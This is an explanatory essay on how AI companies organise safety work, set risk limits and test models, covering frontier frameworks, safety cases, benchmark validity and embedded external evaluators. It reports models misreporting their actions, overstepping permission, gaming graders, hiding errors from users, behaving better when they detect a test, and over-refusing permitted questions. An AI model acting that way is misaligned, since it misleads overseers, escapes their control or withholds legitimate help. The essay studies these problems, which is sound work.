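Companies also have to decide whether to put their safety researchers in a separate team with its own leaders and budget, or to make safety part of the job of every team that trains models or builds products.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a separate team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment work. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, while other teams continued to handle the safety of existing products. OpenAI promised Superalignment a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that July. In one project, the team used a weak model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI that outperforms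 them.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into its other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never supplied the promised fifth. In October 2024 Miles Brundage left OpenAI, and the company closed the AGI Readiness team he led, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for such systems.

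The best argument for a separate team is that it can work on problems that no current product has. An engineer with a launch on Friday will fix faults that might delay it and keep postponing research on AI that doesn't exist yet. Superalignment had a clear mandate to do that research, but it depended for its chips on executives who had other uses for them. Its history is therefore stronger evidence that a promised budget needs protection than that separate teams are a bad idea.

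Keeping a safety team separate can also cause problems even when its budget is secure. A team that learns about a training run after it has started can do little except object, and other staff may come to see safety as somebody else's job. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said the company was becoming more siloed before she left in 2024 and it was getting harder to influence the direction of the technology, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. She also thought constant reorganisation inside some AI companies made the problem worse.

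When companies spread safety researchers among other teams, the researchers work close to the models and can find faults early, but they also report to managers whose main job is to get a model finished. Strauss and colleagues note that company research groups have become more closely tied to product groups, and worry that commercial aims now influence what gets studied. University researchers don't have this problem, but they usually get to study a model only after its release.

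A company can combine the two arrangements by having researchers inside the training teams look for faults while a separate group, with its own computing budget, works on longer-term problems and reviews the training teams' results. Anthropic's transfer of staff from model training to alignment and security in 2026 might help with this, since the transferred staff already know how the models are made.

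Neither company nor university safety research is much use if nobody involved can stop a launch or a training run. Testers who had doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update worked directly with the product, and two employees reportedly warned the company's executives directly about unmonitored tests, but OpenAI went ahead both times.

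## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

Someone who can stop a launch needs a rule for when to stop it. Developers and lawmakers mostly use five rules. They ask whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, whether its risk exceeds a fixed limit, how much it adds to existing dangers, whether it behaves worse than the model before it, and whether its developer can make a convincing written case that it is safe. A model can pass under one rule and fail under another, so the choice of rule often determines whether the model launches.

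### Levels of dangerous ability

Capability thresholds are fairly easy to apply, because the developer measures what a model can do and doesn't have to estimate how likely a disaster is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In biology, a model would reach "Critical", the level above "High", if it could help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or if it could make a biological threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help.

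OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company uses the framework to track a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion because it didn't meet these criteria, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The framework also wouldn't cover the chatbot that worsened one man's depression over several months.

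On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused many Astra jobs in August and strengthened the safeguards before it began releasing the model on 3 September.

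So the threshold changed what the company did. But OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, when it already had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A company that writes the rules for its top level when a model may already have reached it is under pressure to write rules that the model can meet.

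Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn before a model reaches one. Anthropic also has thresholds, such as CB-1. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, puts more weight on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

A threshold determines when a developer needs safeguards, but not how good they have to be. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's own staff judge what is sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch called the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but complained that its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

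### Limits with numbers

Aviation and nuclear regulators set levels of acceptable risk. An absolute limit has to specify both the size of a harm and the chance of it happening, but the rules for AI mostly specify only the size.

| Rule | Harm | Acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| Large passenger aircraft, US and Europe | A system failure likely to destroy the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour, for each such failure |
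| Nuclear reactors, US | Severe damage to the reactor core | A goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No number |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Sufficiently" minimised |
| EU code of practice | Serious risks that the code lists or the company identifies | The company sets its own criteria |

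Regulators worked backwards to get the aviation figure. They wanted failures of an aircraft's systems to cause no more than one serious accident in 10 million flight hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures could each cause one, so they allowed each failure no more than once in a billion hours. The US has a little over 90 nuclear reactors, so if each just met the nuclear goal, the country could expect about one damaged core a century.

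California's SB 53 covers "catastrophic" harm that occurs when a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The Hugging Face attack involved that kind of behaviour but was far below the law's threshold of 50 casualties. An attack that killed 500 people would meet SB 53's definition but would not count as severe under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

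Companies that sign the EU code agree to decide in advance what level of each serious risk they would accept, and to leave a margin for error. They usually define these levels by measurable model abilities. This makes the European approach similar to the companies' own thresholds, except that the European Commission's AI Office can question a company's choices.

No AI law sets a limit of "one in a billion", partly because, as Karnofsky argues, nobody can yet quantify the danger from a future model as regulators can for a reactor. Unlike a reactor's pumps, an AI agent may also look for a way around its safeguards. But a numerical limit can be useful before anyone can prove that a company meets it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, which is about 1% a year. That is a hundred times the annual chance of core damage that American regulators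 aim for at a single reactor, and the harm would be far worse. His figure is a personal guess about the whole industry rather than a measurement, but it shows how far some AI developers' own staff think the industry is from the standards of other dangerous industries.

### Ten small increases

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended judging open models by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that from search engines, textbooks and other companies' models. A developer using this method doesn't need an absolute figure for acceptable risk. The comparison is often sensible, because refusing to repeat information found in every library protects nobody.

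A weakness of judging each model by how much it adds to the current risk is that the current risk can rise with each release. Suppose ten companies release one model each in turn, and each model raises the risk of a biological attack by 10% from its level at that time. Every company can truthfully say that its own model makes only a small difference. But the increases compound, so after ten releases the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start, even though nobody decided that such a large increase was acceptable.

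The problem is worse if two companies have equally dangerous models ready in the same week. Each can argue that releasing its own model adds almost no risk because the other's will soon be available.

A fixed starting point prevents this. If the rule allowed a 10% increase over the original risk, it would block the second release, which would bring the total increase to 21%. OpenAI partly does this in biology, where it compares what a novice could do with its model to what the novice could do with the tools of 2021. But that baseline becomes less realistic every year, because a would-be attacker whom OpenAI refuses could use another company's 2026 model.

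The next step, however, again involves a comparison with a baseline that can change. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose.

### When a competitor goes first

OpenAI's framework goes further and lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

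OpenAI's defence is that a rival's careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If anyone can get instructions for a pathogen from a rival, refusing to answer a biologist's questions slows her work and may not prevent any attacks. Supporters of such clauses also argue that if the more careful companies stopped, the less careful ones would lead the field.

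The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only slows one. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a competitor's block 50. OpenAI could reduce its rate to 60 and still be more protective. If the competitor then dropped to 30, OpenAI could follow it to 40. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether that condition is met. As with any marginal comparison, it would also be measuring added risk from a level the competitor has already raised. The same lapse could also do more harm at the company with more users.

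Anthropic's change was larger. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that, under version 3.0 of its policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's exception therefore depends on its lead over competitors, while OpenAI's depends on whether another developer is careless. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said more vaguely that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

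Each clause looks reasonable alone, but if every leading company has one, the least careful developer can release all the others from their promises. Geoffrey Irving's view that a company doing something very dangerous should just slow down directly contradicts the reasoning behind them. Anthropic itself postponed a training run in November without waiting for its rivals, so a company with such a clause can still choose not to use it. The clauses would be easier to trust if someone other than the company decided when a competitor had triggered them.

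### The model that did worse than its predecessor

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but said on 28 September that it wouldn't. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would proceed with a task without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

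The same model was better at complex tasks and less likely to give up, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. These changes may be connected, because an agent that learns to keep going through obstacles may also keep going when the obstacle is a rule. Jain said the balance was hard to find.

GPT-6.1 Astra failed the comparison with the previous model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also quotes Jain as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests that OpenAI has a fixed standard as well. But the public doesn't know what that standard is. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that the original report didn't even name the two evaluations.

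OpenAI released a model that had reached the company's highest level of dangerous ability in cybersecurity, adding extra safeguards, and then held back the next model because of how it behaved. The decision to hold it back didn't depend on a capability threshold. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists tests of deception and of obeying restrictions under "alignment", separately from the Preparedness thresholds. Giving behavior this priority seems reasonable for agents, since a filter against malicious users doesn't help much when the model itself exceeds its instructions.

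Comparison with the previous model is cheap and easy to understand, but it works only if the previous model was good enough. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks, and Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the results. Astra completed an attack on software suppliers that nobody had authorised in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. If a successor did this in 25% of runs, it would count as an improvement on Astra while being about four times as bad as Sol. Comparing each new model with the best earlier score would avoid this. (The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may sometimes have realised that it was in a simulation.)

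Altman described the cancellation on CNBC as normal business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. He is probably right, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its work. But this makes the case weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that customers loved but that endangered other people. The company still hoped to train future versions from the same base model, and seven weeks later it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on deception.

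### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case combines the results of such tests into an argument that other people can check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that the method comes from safety-critical industries. A case consists of a claim about what is safe and under which conditions, an argument for why the claim should be true, and evidence for each step of the argument.

For example, the company that sells the invoice assistant might write this one (all the details are invented):

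| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the customer's own bookkeepers use the assistant, it won't send email from the director's account without her approval. |
| Argument | It has no password for her account. It can send from there only through a program that waits for her to press "approve". If it finds another way, a monitor will block the message. |
| Evidence | An engineer checked its permissions. In 5,000 trials, testers left a password where the assistant could find it, and no unapproved message got out. In a drill, the monitor blocked 49 of 50 planted messages. |

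A critic can now challenge particular steps. The engineer may have missed a shared mailbox, or the director may press "approve" without reading. And 5,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.06%, even if the trials are a fair sample of real use.

A safety case can show that a model meets a limit, but not what the limit should be, so it can't settle whether 0.06% is low enough. That might be tolerable for embarrassing emails but would be far too high for help with a pathogen. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what is unacceptable before a developer can claim that a system is safe enough.

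Writing down the assumptions is useful even when the case turns out to be wrong. Because OpenAI's staff had written theirs down, they could see in September that their case for a training run no longer held once the agent had reached a public chatbot.

Later that month OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It said that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants was difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. An engineer who makes a wing slightly longer can use physics to predict roughly how it will behave, but a developer who trains a slightly larger model may find that it has learned something nobody planned, which existing tests may not cover.

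In its guidelines, OpenAI asks staff to write dissents, or "pre-mortems", explaining in advance how a training run might go wrong. It also asks for an account of the remaining risk, a way to roll the model back, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz welcomes the list but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about listing dangers one by one, because a list can't show that it is complete. He would also count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. By that standard, the invoice assistant's 5,000 clean trials would look much worse if it had tried the password in 300 of them.

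### Who sets the limit?

For now, companies mostly decide for themselves. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, and Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). These people know the models best, but they also work for or oversee the organisation that profits from a release, while much of the harm would fall on others.

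Habli argues that an engineer can estimate a risk but can't determine whether it is acceptable, because that depends on who bears it and what they get in return. He wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. For accidents during training, Mowshowitz suggests that some risk is acceptable if the company could easily pay for the possible damage and does pay. If the damage could be unlimited, the company can't compensate anyone for it and has a much weaker claim to decide alone.

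A joint standards body would at least stop each company from assessing its own work. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was developing one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

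The companies modeled their planned authority on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body, but brokers who deal with the public must join it, and it can fine or expel them. A government agency supervises it. The planned authority would have no government oversight. Its enforcement powers were still undecided in September, and without them a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

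Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted federal oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays an account in which a draft White House order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected, and the White House told the companies to agree among themselves first. The working group hadn't settled whether the proposed authority should test models itself. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments, and some critics feared that the authority would become a barrier to newcomers. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejects common oversight and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Nobody would then be responsible for the combined risk, such as the total of ten separate 10% increases.

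A regulator could do that, and it could also decide when one company's carelessness excuses another's. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests frontier models, but ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt it has the money and expertise. Courts can also step in, and in September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked one to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails. But a judge can stop only the defendant, and the risk comes from the whole industry. OpenAI made a similar point when it replied that it was open to working with states on rules for every company.

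Because the public can't vote on each model, elected legislators can decide which harms are large enough for the law to prevent and how unlikely those harms must be. Regulators can turn those limits into tests, and developers can supply evidence that their models pass. Aviation works roughly this way, but the arrangement can fail. Before two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the American regulator had delegated much of the plane's certification work to Boeing.

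## Do safety tests measure safety?

A limit on risk is only as good as the tests that show whether a model meets it, and most tests measure something narrower than safety. A capability test of the invoice assistant would check whether it can find a password and get into the director's mailbox if someone tells it to. A test of its "propensity" (what a model tends to do) would check whether it does so when its only instruction is to get the invoices paid. A test of the safeguards would check whether the permissions and monitors stop it if it tries.

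A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. An assistant that leaves the password alone in 1,000 trials may still use it for a fraudster with a cleverly worded request, and a filter that blocks fraudsters may miss what the assistant does unprompted.

The one exception is a model that can't do the harmful thing, because its tendencies and safeguards then hardly matter. But inability is hard to prove, because refusals can hide an ability. Testers can also mistake inability for protection. For example, when OpenAI (2025) tested two of Anthropic's Claude models, the models resisted some attacks that translated a harmful request into languages such as Guaraní, apparently because they didn't understand the language well enough. A successor that understands Guaraní better might fall for the same attack.

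### Scores that rise with ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether popular safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measured anything besides general ability. The researchers took 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's "capabilities score".

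They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low. In this table, a higher safety score always means a safer result.

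| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages (used in research on oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
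| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it studied closely tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model, then present the improvement as safety progress, which is called safetywashing.

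ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both about morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is wrong and MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. More capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on MACHIAVELLI. Ren and colleagues think this difference between what a model knows and what it tends to do may be general, but they warn against assuming it holds for any particular benchmark without measuring.

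In the biology row, WMDP's correlation with capability is about as strong as QuALITY's, but negative, because WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge. A company can't improve its WMDP score by building a more capable model, so the researchers don't count the test as prone to safetywashing.

The way a test scores answers can also matter more than its subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model always gives confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*, its score is (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), and only the first term measures calibration.

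Suppose one model always says it is 50% sure and is right half the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.25, or 0.25. Another model always says it is 80% sure and is right 90% of the time. It is less well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.10, which looks much better because lower scores are better. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure that used only the first term, which reflects calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation.

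A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that makes fewer false medical claims because it knows more medicine is less likely to hurt a patient. Ren and colleagues accept this but conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that bigger models won't fix. A researcher can also use a correlated benchmark fairly by trying a new method on one fixed model. Ren and colleagues reply that people ignore rules about how a benchmark should be used. For example, BBQ, a test of bias, includes, for comparison, questions whose answers are stated in the text. Scores on these questions correlated with capability at 76.8%, and Google DeepMind still reported them as a measure of safety.

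### Does a bias test measure bias?

Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to report how strongly every new safety benchmark correlates with capability. Later work has asked more broadly about "construct validity", which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that the ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. If these tests all measured bias, their rankings should be similar to one another and different from those of reasoning tests. The finding fits the 2024 result. A bank that chose a model by its BBQ accuracy might only be getting better reasoning when it wanted fairer lending decisions.

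*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed the design of roughly 210 safety benchmarks. Only 38% explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard, and 68% used a single exchange between user and model. Single-exchange tests miss harm that builds slowly, as in the depressed man's case, and can't detect an agent that goes wrong on the fortieth step of a task.

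In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on AI benchmarks of all kinds. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a test with 200 questions, the difference between 90% and 92% is four answers, which could easily be due to chance. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that more than half of the benchmarks in that review either used a contested definition of what they measured or had no definition at all.

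Models may not have a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that HarmBench, a popular set of such requests, can measure this tendency only if it exists. A model might refuse to explain bomb-making but still write racist jokes, in which case a single score for both would not describe how it handles either.

These reviews show that many tests are poorly designed or justified, but not that their results are wrong. A badly defined test can still catch a dangerous model, but it is weaker evidence when a model passes.

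### Two companies test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and published the results in August. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models for the tests, so the results mostly reflect the models' tendencies and don't show how ChatGPT or Claude would have behaved with every safeguard on.

OpenAI asked its own o3 model, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 factual questions without letting them search the web. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 answered far more often. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but made more false claims. On a second set of short factual questions, all three models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

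Which of them is safer depends on the scoring. Suppose two models each get 100 questions, with these invented results:

| | Cautious model | Willing model |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 70 | 10 |
| Right | 15 | 45 |
| Wrong | 15 | 45 |

The cautious model is safer if the score counts errors, the willing model is better if it counts correct answers, and the two tie if it measures accuracy on the questions they answered. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, the cautious model scores 15(1 − *c*) and the willing one 45(1 − *c*), so the willing model scores higher when *c* is below 1 and lower when *c* is above 1. A wrong release date for a film does almost no harm, while a wrong dose of a medicine could kill someone, so choosing *c* requires knowing what people will use the model for.

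In OpenAI's test about real people, a single wrong detail also made the whole answer count as false, which affected the result. This rule favours short answers and refusals, because a biography with ten independent details, each 95% likely to be right, is entirely right only about 60% of the time.

Claude did not refuse more often in Anthropic's tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI "auditor" held long conversations with each model in extreme situations, some of which involved harmless work such as routine computer security. o3 refused inappropriately most often, in about 4% of conversations, while Sonnet 4 did so in less than 1%. A model can therefore refuse often when asked about birth dates but rarely when asked to do computer security work, or the reverse.

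By contrast, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks, when their standing instructions encouraged it. Bowman and colleagues found that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models.

Errors by automatic graders also distorted results. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, a landlord who despised babies and disabled people asked how to word his rejections of them. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which told him to apply the same lawful criteria to every applicant. After checking many such cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's own reasoning models on that test.

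In another test, each model had developer instructions to speak only in poems, and a user then described what sounded like a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice. All of them failed under the test's scoring, though OpenAI rightly regarded the plain advice as good behaviour.

Both companies warned against exact comparisons. OpenAI had built many of its tests to find weaknesses in its own models, and Anthropic used a Claude model as the judge. All six models are now old. The exercise is still good evidence that a competitor's tests can find problems a developer has missed, and that someone has to read the answers as well as the scores.

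### A model that knows it is being tested

A model's answers in a safety test are weak evidence of safety if it behaved better because it knew it was being tested. "Evaluation awareness" means that a model recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, worked with OpenAI to measure this awareness from what a model wrote in its reasoning. The measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run.

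Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never breaks it when it recognises a test. Testers will see it break the rule 9.8% of the time if it recognises 2% of tests, 7.9% if it recognises 20.6%, and 1% if it recognises 90%. In the last case the agent would look ten times as safe as it is, even though its behaviour in real use is the same in all three.

The increase is therefore alarming, even though the 20.6% by itself is not, because further training could improve safety scores without making the model safer. The figure comes from a single run and could be too low, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is, because a model that thinks it is in a made-up story may behave worse than it would in a real office.

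More recent research supports this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's work with OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of testing and oversight affects their behaviour. As reinforcement learning continued, models could also become more inclined to do what a grader would prefer, even when the user had asked for something else. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

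Cheating can spoil a test of ability too. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the longest programming task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

A reassuring result needs support from evidence that the model had less reason to treat as a test. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align and control it:

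- Training didn't reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming found no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

Only the second is about passing tests. The others require training records, logs and working monitors, which outsiders normally can't see.

### Who does the testing?

Developers run most safety tests themselves and profit from a good result. Government institutes have no product to sell, but they have depended largely on what companies agree to share. Companies also bring in outside specialists. OpenAI, for example, has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4.

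The terms of outside testing can limit what the public learns. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, so readers could at least take it into account.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, far too late to catch something like the Hugging Face attack. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and no test of the model can check those procedures.

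Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without giving anyone the employee-like access that Amodei and Altman had promised earlier that month.

Anthropic has come closer to the original promise. In October it gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as its own risk assessment staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that this is the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level, including the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

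OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's work most directly addresses the validity of safety tests. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

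The table compares METR's earlier terms at OpenAI with two of the new arrangements.

| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | Two versions of one model, its reasoning, and the company's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems; Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the team | No approval needed. Anthropic can ask to remove narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design |
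| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months, limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and to approved staff | Apollo publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |

### Less than an employee

The main complaint about OpenAI's programme is that Altman promised more. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a training run might well decide not to approach the team.

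Shortly before the programme began, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The published terms support his main point, though he may have reason to resent the company.

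In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose credible groups and deserves credit for doing this voluntarily. He agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment, and notes that OpenAI linked it to the weaker White House accord without mentioning that commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. In a later essay, he writes that neither company has delivered full employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

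Under the publication rules, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That right is valuable because readers can give less weight to a conclusion when they know what evidence is missing. But if OpenAI removes the evidence for a finding, readers still have to take Apollo's word for it.

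Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture fails that standard because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is a better choice for work that the public has to trust.

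Independent evaluations can still have too few evaluators. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responds that banks get whole teams with decades of established practice behind them. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Any problems they find could still be important, but if they find none, that would be only weak evidence that none exist.

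Access also doesn't give evaluators power over what a company decides. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on those decisions. None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run.

### Report cards for companies

Some outsiders grade the companies as well as their models. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The institute gathers public evidence about each company's practices and sends the company a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then gives letter grades. Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the July 2025 edition, a C+.

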